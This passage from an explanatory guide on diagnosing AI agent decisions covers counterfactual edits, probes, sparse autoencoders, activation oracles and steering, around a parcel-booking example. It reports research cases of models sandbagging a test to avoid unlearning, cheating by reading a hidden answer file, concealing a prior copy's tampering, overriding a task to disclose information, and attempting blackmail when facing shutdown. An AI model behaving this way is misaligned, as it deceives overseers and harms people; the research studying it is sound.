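5. Take the explanation that fits best so far and look for an edit that could prove it wrong. If the agent was protecting the medicine, it should go back to the standard carrier when the parcel contains printed leaflets. If it still books express in 27 of 30 runs, the medicine was not the reason.

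The leaflet edit leaves all five lines in place but changes what is at stake, so it tests the goal behind the booking, which no score for a single line can do. The engineer should also make an edit that ought to have no effect, such as renaming the depot. If that changes the booking rate, the agent is sensitive to small changes of wording, and the engineer needs to test every other edit in several wordings.

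### How many runs an edit needs

The share of express bookings in n runs has a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true rate. With 30 runs at 90 percent, that is about 5.5 percentage points. To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the engineer needs roughly this many runs of each version:

n ≈ 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the edit has no effect and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

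| Rates to tell apart | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 90% and 50% | about 17 |

Thirty runs are enough to show that an edit halved the booking rate, but too few to rule out that the discount made the agent 10 percentage points more likely to choose express. A manager should therefore read "no effect" as "no large effect". If the engineer tests 20 edits that do nothing, on average one will still look significant at the 5 percent level, so the engineer should confirm any surprising result with fresh runs.

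### A funding pitch and a legal review

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz (2026), advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, published the most detailed use of this procedure, which they call model forensics. They wanted to know whether an AI system that does something alarming is malicious or confused. They worked only with text, so their methods don't require access to a model's internals.

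In the main case, the language model Kimi K2.5 had to make a Myanmar-based company's funding pitch as compelling as possible before it was emailed to an investor. A legal review in the company's files revealed that the main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance content with mundane text, the rate fell to zero, so the disclosures were a response to the surveillance content.

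After reading transcripts, the researchers listed possible motives and made at least one edit for most of them.

| Edit | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Human rights content removed (the client tracks vehicles instead of people) | 35% |
| Sentence about an automated, rarely reviewed workflow removed | 51% |
| Investor risks replaced by a statement that investors face none | 54% |
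| Legal assessment added, stating that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Statement added that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Country changed from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Several edits combined | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content reduced disclosures more than any other change in this list, but more than half remained. The researchers eliminated almost all of them only when they removed several causes at once.

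The country's effect, which seems unimportant in the table, became clear only after the researchers removed the ethical and legal triggers. It then depended on whether the file still suggested that the company was misrepresenting itself to investors.

| With the ethical and legal triggers removed | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation cue present | 18% | 13% |
| Misrepresentation cue removed | 19% | 3% |

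Removing the misrepresentation cue did nothing by itself, and changing the country did little. Doing both removed most of the remaining disclosures, much as deleting both the forecast and the repair note did for the express bookings. Removing the stronger causes also reduces the number of runs needed to measure a weak one. By the sample-size formula, reliably telling 65 percent from 59 percent takes about 1,000 runs of each version, while telling 19 percent from 3 percent takes fewer than 60.

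The model's written justifications suggested a different order of importance. When Singh and Kroiz required a justification for each change to the email, nearly all of those in disclosing runs mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law. Only 84 percent mentioned ethical concerns, although removing the ethical content had reduced disclosure about three times as much as any comparable edit to the legal review. Yet when they asked the model to rank its motives after the run, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the edits. Because the two answers conflict, the model's stated reasons alone would not have shown which one to believe.

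Another experiment complicates this conclusion. The researchers kept the files the same and changed the recipient of the email. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 65 percent to new investors, 56 percent to a company considering a takeover, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. They infer that the model was mainly warning people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information, because a purely ethical objection would have led it to disclose at more similar rates across recipients.

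Changing the email's recipient from investors to landlords lowered disclosure by 54 points, compared with 30 points for removing the ethical content. So ethical concern was the strongest cause only among those tested by editing the files and instructions, and the frequently cited concern for investors may have mattered more than the 11-point drop suggests. But the effect of changing the recipient is also ambiguous, because it changes what people normally put in such an email, and few would discuss a client's conduct with a landlord whatever their motives.

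### What an edit changes for the model

Singh and Kroiz consider these edits by far their most effective method, but they warn that it is hard to know what an edit has changed, because an engineer controls the words in the context but has to guess how the model interprets them.

One of their cases shows how an edit can fail to take effect. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, took an arithmetic test after reading in documentation that a score above 50 percent would lead to it being "unlearned" instead of deployed. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5 percent of runs, which looks like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the user wanted it to do badly. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the goal was to measure its maximum ability accurately, it still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. In many of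 these runs, it mentioned the sentence but gave the documentation priority. When they combined edits that clarified the documentation, the rate fell to 4.2 percent. If they had stopped after the first edit, they would have concluded that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour.

An edit can also introduce a new cause of the behavior. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model related to Kimi K2.5, had to find a secret number using hints that were wrong 30 percent of the time. In 76.8 percent of runs, it cheated by reading the file that contained the number. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell to 56.5 percent. But the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The 20-point drop may therefore understate the effect of presenting the task as a serious assessment.

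Even a small difference in wording can matter. In a variant of the funding case, the surveillance was used to relocate people for a government building project. A general assurance that everything was lawful cut disclosure from 62 to 33 percent, whereas an assurance that cited particular laws cut it only to 46 percent. Singh and Kroiz say they are unsure why the general assurance had the larger effect.

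They recommend reading the model's reasoning after each edit to see whether its interpretation has changed. In the main funding case, after the ethical content was removed, the written justifications no longer mentioned human rights, and mentions of ethical concerns fell from 84 to 26 percent, so the edit had worked, though not completely. This check only works if the written reasoning is informative, so they also recommend changing the same factor in several unrelated ways. For the cold store, the engineer could add a message that the repair finished yesterday, list the store as open in a status table, or describe it as in normal use. If all three versions give similar booking rates, the wording is unlikely to be the cause.

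Even a large effect can have more than one interpretation. In another test, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making the questions too easy, to stop the developers from assessing the model for use in weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs, compared with 7.4 percent when a human whistleblower had tampered with the test instead. The researchers favoured the explanation that R1 concealed the tampering to stay consistent with its earlier copy. Because R1 might instead have trusted its own note more, they also checked how often its reasoning expressed doubt about the note. The rates were similar, at 12.2 percent with the earlier copy and 16.6 percent with the whistleblower, which counts against a difference in trust as the explanation. Concealment fell considerably when they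 deleted a sentence in which the earlier copy hoped the reader would understand, so an appeal for sympathy was part of the cause.

A later paper, *Model Incrimination*, extends the approach to six test environments. Since nobody has independent knowledge of why a model acted, it requires several independent experiments to point to the same cause. It concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because of a real disposition towards less effort. The researchers found no evidence that the model believed it was acting against the user's wishes, but possible flaws in their tests limited their confidence that it had no such belief. The engineer has the same difficulty with the discount. If an edit changes nothing, the discount may not have mattered or the edit may have been poor.

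### Finding the boundary

Removing a cue shows whether it matters, but a manager writing a rule also needs to know how much of the cue it takes to matter. The engineer can find out with graded edits, which set one quantity to a series of values. Singh and Kroiz did this in the secret number task by varying how reliable the hints were. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated less as the hints became more reliable, and in only 8.1 percent of runs when they were perfectly reliable. Most of the cheating was therefore a response to the difficulty of the task.

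For the parcel, suppose the engineer states that the cold store is working and changes only the forecast.

| Forecast, with the cold store working | Express bookings in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| 18 °C | 4 |
| 24 °C | 9 |
| 28 °C | 21 |
| 34 °C | 25 |

A common way to summarise such results is to fit an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the forecast, x₀ is the forecast at which the agent books express half the time, and k measures how sharply it switches. These counts give an x₀ of about 26 °C, with a margin of error of about 2 degrees, and a k of about 0.24. The express booking rate rises gradually, taking more than 18 degrees to go from 10 to 90 percent. This is partly due to sampling. If the booking depended on a single token, halving the model's sampling temperature would double k and leave x₀ unchanged.

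The curve also predicts that the agent will book express in about 71 percent of runs at 30 °C, which the engineer can check with new runs. Singh and Kroiz suggest using predictions for untested conditions to measure how well researchers understand a behaviour. They would have had little confidence in such predictions for one model in the tampering test, because the effect of who had tampered depended on the reason for the tampering.

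Now suppose the dispatcher tells the manager that, as a rule of thumb, the packaging keeps a parcel cool overnight up to about 25 °C. That is close to the agent's halfway point, but it doesn't show that the agent follows the same rule, because the dispatcher worries about heat only when the cold store is shut. To compare the two, the engineer also has to run a cool evening with the store shut. Suppose that run gives 26 express bookings.

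| Situation | Dispatcher | Agent's express bookings in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 34 °C, store shut | Express | 27 |
| 34 °C, store working | Standard | 25 |
| 18 °C, store shut | Standard | 26 |
| 18 °C, store working | Standard | 4 |

The dispatcher books express when the night is hot and the store is shut, while the agent usually books it when either is true. They agree on the evening that started the investigation, but the agent will pay for express on many evenings when the dispatcher would not. The manager may accept the extra cost for caution, or tell the agent to check both conditions. The table fills in the sixth item on the interview checklist, what would have changed the decision, with measured rates instead of a recollection.

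### Restarting a long run

The parcel case is simple because the agent only reads a few lines and makes a booking. In a longer run, an agent may search the web, write files and send messages before it takes the action that needs explaining. Each new run needs an environment where the agent can act.

The simplest solution is to replay the recorded tool results. This works until the agent makes a request it didn't make the first time, such as asking a different courier for a price, because there is no recorded answer to replay. The engineer can instead restore a copy of the files and databases as they were and let the tools run. But outside services may have changed since then, and the copy must not be able to place real bookings. A language model can also invent the missing tool results, although the agent may then respond to details that the real service would never have returned. With any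 of these methods, the tool results have to stay consistent with the edit throughout the run. If the engineer changes the forecast to 18 °C and the agent later checks a weather service that returns 34 °C, the run will test how the agent handles conflicting forecasts.

The starting point can affect the result as much as the edit does. Kimi K2.5 cheated at the secret number task in only 6 of 99 ordinary runs. When Singh and Kroiz kept just the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and let the model continue from there, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. That paragraph discussed the rules and constraints of the task but contained no plan to cheat. In the related Kimi K2 Thinking, runs that began with more reasoning of this kind ended in cheating more often.

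If the engineer restarts after such a paragraph, edits to earlier cues may appear to do nothing. Restarting from the beginning measures the whole effect of an edit but takes the most computation. As a compromise, the engineer can restart at several points without editing anything and see where the rate of the action jumps. In a run of 60 steps, the engineer can try step 30 first, then step 15 or 45, to narrow down where the action became likely. This works best if there was a single turning point.

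The same method can be applied to individual sentences of reasoning. In the tampering test, the researchers took two of R1's runs and generated 50 continuations from just before each sentence of its reasoning and 50 from just after. The difference in concealment rate between the two sets measures the sentence's effect. In a run that ended in concealment, R1's observation that the previous copy had already done the tampering had the largest effect, raising the rate by about 21 points. Two runs are too few to generalise from. But the researchers also repeatedly rejected sentences about the earlier copy's identity while R1 was reasoning, and concealment fell from 46.9 to 33.0 percent.

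Rerunning the agent does not recreate the original event. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an earlier forensic analysis of an autonomous agent, which identified the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Reruns show how likely the express booking was in that context and which changes would have made it less likely. The rarer the booking becomes when a suspected cause is removed, the stronger the evidence that it contributed to the original booking.

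### Letting a language model choose the experiments

Designing edits takes a person's time, so an organisation with many departures to explain might want to automate it. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, tried this with simulated traffic. In their system, AXIS, a language model receives a question about a vehicle and investigates it by giving commands to a driving simulator. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently from a chosen moment, or query what one was doing. It revises its explanation after each result, for up to ten rounds, and used about five on average.

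In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and brakes to turn right, and the car behind changes to the left lane. When asked why, GPT-4.1 without the simulator wrongly answered that the first car had moved ahead and created space. In an example investigation with AXIS, the language model removes the first car, and the second stays in its lane. The model then puts the first car back and makes the second stay in its lane, which worsens safety and efficiency. It also checks a third vehicle and finds that it had no influence. The resulting explanation gives the cause of the lane change and the alternative, which was to stay in the lane.

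The researchers tested five language models on ten scenarios, with up to three questions for each scenario. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with one written by experts and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. Claude 3.5 also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the first figure is for the language model alone and the second is for the model with AXIS.

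| Language model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness improved for all five models and goal prediction for four, but prediction of the next action improved for two and got worse for three. Without an explanation, Claude 3.5 predicted 56 percent of goals and 53 percent of next actions, so the explanations from DeepSeek-R1 with AXIS didn't help it predict goals or actions. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59 to 73 percent would be three more correct answers.

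The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage, because Gyevnár and colleagues scored its explanation from every round and reported the one with the best combination of correctness and preference scores. The language model alone had no such series of explanations. They report that AXIS's explanations from intermediate rounds could also beat the language model alone. No people judged the explanations, and the researchers found that Claude 3.5 often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may not want.

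AXIS identified the main causes when every vehicle drove sensibly. When another driver behaved irrationally, the language models mostly ignored that behaviour, apparently because they assumed that everyone follows the rules, and they never proposed an experiment in which a vehicle acted irrationally. They also did badly when the cause was a vehicle hidden behind a building, even though their instructions mentioned possible hidden vehicles. A language model investigating the express booking would probably test the heat, the cold store and the deadline, but it might never test whether the agent books express because that carrier comes first in the list. The engineer should therefore add some unreasonable hypotheses by hand.

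## Reading the model's internal states

The edits left one result unexplained. On a cool evening with the cold store shut, the agent booked express in 26 of 30 runs, even though the packaging would have kept the medicine cold by the dispatcher's rule of thumb. The agent may have wrongly treated the medicine as at risk, or it may avoid any depot with a reported problem. A manager could correct a mistake about the risk by telling the agent how long the packaging keeps medicine cold, but that wouldn't stop the agent from avoiding depots with reported problems.

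The two explanations differ on the second item of the interview checklist, what the agent took the repair note to mean. Deleting the note shows only whether it affects the agent's behavior. Researchers read a model's activations to find out how it interprets a cue.

### A probe for one property

Suppose the engineer wants a linear probe, a small classifier, for "cold chain at risk" (the cold chain is the unbroken refrigeration of goods from sender to recipient). The engineer could write 400 short logistics messages, half of them about goods in danger of warming up, run the model on each, and record the activation h at the last token in one layer. The probe's output is

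p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 for messages about goods at risk and 0 for the others. The user then gets a number between 0 and 1 for any new activation.

Probes can also detect decisions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether two open models would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks tested. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used a simpler method to identify which tool a model would choose. They averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool, then checked which average was closest to the activation for a new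 request. The tool with the second-closest average may be the alternative the agent passed over.

In the parcel example, the probe's output might be 0.30 after the forecast and rise to 0.94 after the cold-store note. The engineer then reads the probe in all four situations from the earlier test, just before the agent starts reasoning about carriers.

| Situation | Express bookings in 30 runs | Probe output |
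|---|---|---|
| 34 °C, store shut | 27 | 0.94 |
| 34 °C, store working | 25 | 0.81 |
| 18 °C, store shut | 26 | 0.88 |
| 18 °C, store working | 4 | 0.12 |

The third reading is nearly as high as the first, which suggests that the agent treats the medicine as at risk even on a cool night. A third reading of 0.15 would have favoured the other explanation, that the agent avoids depots with problems.

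These readings show that the property can be read from the activations at this layer, but not that it caused the booking. The probe may not even be detecting risk to the medicine. Many of the training messages about goods at risk probably mention broken equipment, so the probe may have learned to detect breakdowns instead. The engineer can check by replacing the medicine with printed leaflets. If the output stays near 0.88, the probe is responding to something other than a risk to the goods.

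Wu and colleagues found a similar problem. A separate text encoder given only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did, so the activations might have reflected only the topic of the request. They therefore also tested airline tasks, in which all the tools share a topic, and a probe still predicted the next call better than their controls. The engineer could run a similar check by training a classifier on the words of the logistics messages alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe is poor evidence that the model interpreted the words in any particular way.

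### Features without a chosen property

A probe can find only what the engineer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to be active for one kind of content. It approximates the activation as

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where c is a constant vector, each d_i is a feature's direction, and f_i is how active the feature is. A common training objective is to minimise

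‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

with every f_i at zero or above. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few of the many thousands of features are active at once. The user gets a list of active features with their strengths. For the repair note, the list might include refrigeration, equipment out of service and spoiled goods.

Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most, and the resulting labels can be inaccurate. The autoencoder can also lack a feature for the relevant concept. For example, it might have features for refrigeration and breakdowns but none for a broken cold chain.

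### Questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one by training a copy of the model being studied on about a million examples. They added the recorded activation to the oracle's own activations at a placeholder in the question, and trained the oracle to make the correct answer more probable. Some questions were about instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a property of a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the point where the activation was recorded.

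The user can ask the oracle any question, such as "Does the assistant think the goods are at risk?", and get an answer in ordinary language. Of these tools, using it is the most like asking follow-up questions in an interview. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

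An oracle can answer correctly without having read the model's interpretation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it may instead reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. It would then answer the question about the parcel just as anyone who had read the forecast and the repair note would. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues also asked oracles about facts that researchers had trained into a model but that didn't appear in the text. Accuracy was about 14 percent on open models and 35 percent on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

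### Descriptions tested by reconstruction

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the correct full description of an activation. A method from Anthropic avoids this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second receives only the description and computes an activation R(z) from it. Training minimises the average squared difference:

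L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

A description therefore scores well if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which another model guessed what a language model would be thinking about at that point. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Paraphrasing the final descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning, not in a hidden code.

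The user gets four or five short text descriptions of each activation without having to ask a question. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool returned its answer and relied on its own result. The transcript doesn't contain this information, which falls under "what the agent expected next" on the checklist.

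In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. To confirm this, they had to search the data, where they found examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper reader that needs no training. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in an activation affects the model's final layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

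J = E [ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual output step scores every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say. For a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. The lens can't show how the listed words are related, and a concept without a one-token name may not appear clearly.

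| Tool | What the user gets for the repair note | Checklist items it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A number for "cold chain at risk" | What the cue was taken to mean; the alternative, if there is a probe for each carrier |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | Cues noticed; what they were taken to mean |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a chosen question | What the cue was taken to mean; the goal; follow-up questions |
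| Natural language autoencoder | A few snippets of text | What the cue was taken to mean; what the agent expected; leads on where the knowledge came from |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | What the cue was taken to mean; what the agent expected |

None of these readings gives the conditions that would have changed the decision. The engineer still needs reruns for that.

### From a reading to a cause

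Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a property readable in a model's internal states also affected what the model did. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or detect a switch to another language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens output about equally often in all four tasks.

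The researchers then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Across eight passages, this changed the answers to the first two tasks on essentially every trial. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The swap had no effect on two other tasks, although the word "Spanish" was just as readable in them. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

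The engineer can test the probe for the parcel with a similar intervention, called steering. The usual steering direction is the difference between two averages,

v = mean(h for goods at risk) − mean(h for other goods)

and the software adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

A negative α should make the model treat the goods as safer. Suppose that on the hot evening it gives these results:

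| Change to the activations | Express bookings in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Subtract the risk direction | 9 |
| Subtract a random direction of the same length | 26 |

This would be good evidence that the direction can influence the booking. The random direction matters because any large disturbance might change what the agent does. Wu and colleagues included this control and found that steering switched the call to a chosen tool in 56 to 78 percent of tool pairs, depending on the model, while random vectors switched at most 3 of 210 pairs. Esakkiraja and colleagues used a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task as their control, and it changed no decisions. Their tool-calling direction changed 11 to 79 percent of decisions at the strongest settings when the models reasoned before acting.

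Steering can also succeed merely by making the model more likely to write a particular word. Wu and colleagues found that in the last layer, raising the score of the tool's name worked at least as well as steering. In the middle layers of three models, steering switched more calls than raising the score did, so the direction there represented more than the name. The engineer can test whether the direction only favors a word by rewriting the context so that the standard carrier has refrigerated vans and the express courier doesn't. If the direction represents risk to the medicine, adding it should now produce more standard bookings.

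Another intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. The engineer could take the activation at the end of the repair line from a run in which the cold store was working and put it in the same place in the original context. If express bookings fall, that activation carries something the booking depends on. A patched activation is less artificial than a steered one because the model produced it in another run. But patching transfers everything in the activation that differs between the two runs, so it doesn't show which property mattered.

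When an intervention has no effect, the property may still have mattered. The model must use the language of a passage in some form to continue writing in that language, even though changing the "Spanish" direction had no effect on that task. Similarly, the agent could represent the risk to the medicine in several ways and use one that the probe doesn't detect.

### Two readings confirmed by intervention

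Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to steer the model. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude always gave an odd number when the line was absent and almost always gave an even one when it was present. It never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt an activation from each version, and used the difference as a steering direction. They averaged this direction over five descriptions and added it at a single token in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The steering is unlikely to have worked by promoting a word, since the edit changed what the model associated with even numbers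 and didn't mention odd ones. However, the result is fragile because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through the public interface.

A simpler edit in the same paper replaced a planned rhyme, "rabbit", with "mouse". Steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

In the experiment most relevant to how an agent interprets its situation, Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated company, where it learned from emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. While the model read the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens output, which suggests it took the situation to be a test. The researchers then removed the directions for these and related words from the activations and ran the model 30 times on each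 of six versions of the scenario.

| | Unchanged | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The interpretation therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour. It wasn't the only cause, because the model still refused in most runs after the removal, usually on ethical grounds. A manager asking about the parcel would want similar information about how the agent interpreted the situation and how much that affected what it did.

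### Side effects

Steering can change more than the engineer intended. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asked for a song, but the model's only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it set the volume to 100 and wrote reasoning that presented this as the right way to play the song. In other runs, steered models invented facts or dismissed constraints they had just acknowledged. Steering also made the reasoning much longer in most settings. The written reasoning in a steered run therefore can't be used to explain why the agent acted as it did in the original run.

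A large α can also push an activation outside the range the model produces in ordinary use, where the model's response may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) compared adding a direction with fixing the activation's position along that direction. Both affected whether the model called a tool, but fixing the position gave less control, which suggests that adding the direction does more than change the reading. In the parcel example, the engineer can keep α small enough that the steered probe outputs stay within the range seen in unsteered runs, and check that the agent still fills in the address and date correctly.

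### When the readings are wrong

The descriptions from natural language autoencoders contain many false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a description that wrongly placed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in the context. Users can catch such an error by checking the text, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore advises users to look for themes and confirm them with independent methods.

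Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than specific details, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. If "risk of heat damage" appeared at eight of the last ten tokens, it would deserve more trust than a single mention of insulin. But the researchers could test this only for statements about the text. A recurring mention of heat might reflect the forecast rather than a judgement about the medicine.

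With oracles, the question can also suggest the answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question changed oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often gives wrong answers, and that it answers even when its confidence is low. The engineer should ask about the parcel in several wordings, including some that suggest the discount or the complaint as the reason.

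What each tool can read also depends on the layer. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle produced descriptions that mentioned those flaws, but one trained two-thirds of the way through the model didn't. Steering also depends on the layer. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* found that the relevant representation had not yet formed in early layers, and that in late layers steering increasingly affected the output instead of the decision. An engineer who tries every layer will probably find one where the probe seems to work, so it is safer to choose the layer using other bookings before probing the one in question.

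### Who can use these tools

All five readers need activations, and getting them normally requires the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can recompute the activations later by passing the saved context through the model, so an organisation doesn't have to store them during every run.

The tools need very different amounts of compute. A trained probe needs one multiplication and sum per activation. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical for contexts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Part of the training for an open model with 27 billion parameters took them a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. They have released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so an engineer who uses one of those models can skip the training. The engineer can also read only a few tokens, such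 as the end of the repair note and the last token before the carrier's name.

Most organisations that deploy a closed model don't have its weights, so they can't use these tools on it. The results above for Claude models came from researchers with access that customers don't have. A customer could run an open model on the same five lines and read its activations, but the readings would show how the open model interprets a broken cold store. To learn how its own agent interpreted the note, the customer would need the developer's help or would have to run its agents on an open model from the start.

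## Whether internal readings add to what the transcript shows

On the cool evening with the cold store shut, the probe for risk to the medicine gave 0.88. The engineer might have reached the same conclusion from the transcript alone, since chilled medicine and a broken cold store both appear in it. A reading is worth taking only if the engineer learns something from it that a careful reader of the transcript would miss or get wrong.

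To measure that, researchers need cases with known answers, but nobody knows the causes of most behaviour. They can instead measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input. The edit that replaces the medicine with leaflets is one such test of an explanation for the express booking.

Earlier tests of this kind mostly used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, using their system CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

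### From an odd answer to a testable claim

CHIVE works in four stages:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. The main evaluation used 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** A second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
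3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how far the rate has moved. It runs roughly 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE keeps the investigations that score at least 8.

In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30. Other names gave error rates in between.

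| Parameter names | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

"Max" and "min" rarely caused the error separately, so the two names worked in combination. The formula used earlier for the forecast and the repair note gives an interaction of 87 − 17 − 7 + 3 = 66 points. The agent also ruled out the possibility that the rest of the script had caused Gemma's error, because the error was just as common when the function appeared alone.

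An investigation like this costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating and judging models, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Verification accounts for $0.75 of the $1.90 because CHIVE uses five judgements, though Karvonen and colleagues think one would probably be enough. The prompts were no longer than 8,000 characters, so a long agent run would cost more to investigate.

The researchers then turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by 15 or less. They dropped the claims in between, which keeps chance variation from deciding the label. The false claims are plausible because the agent had considered each edit worth testing. The labels depend only on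 measured rates, not on the agent's written explanations, many of which the researchers expect to be partly wrong.

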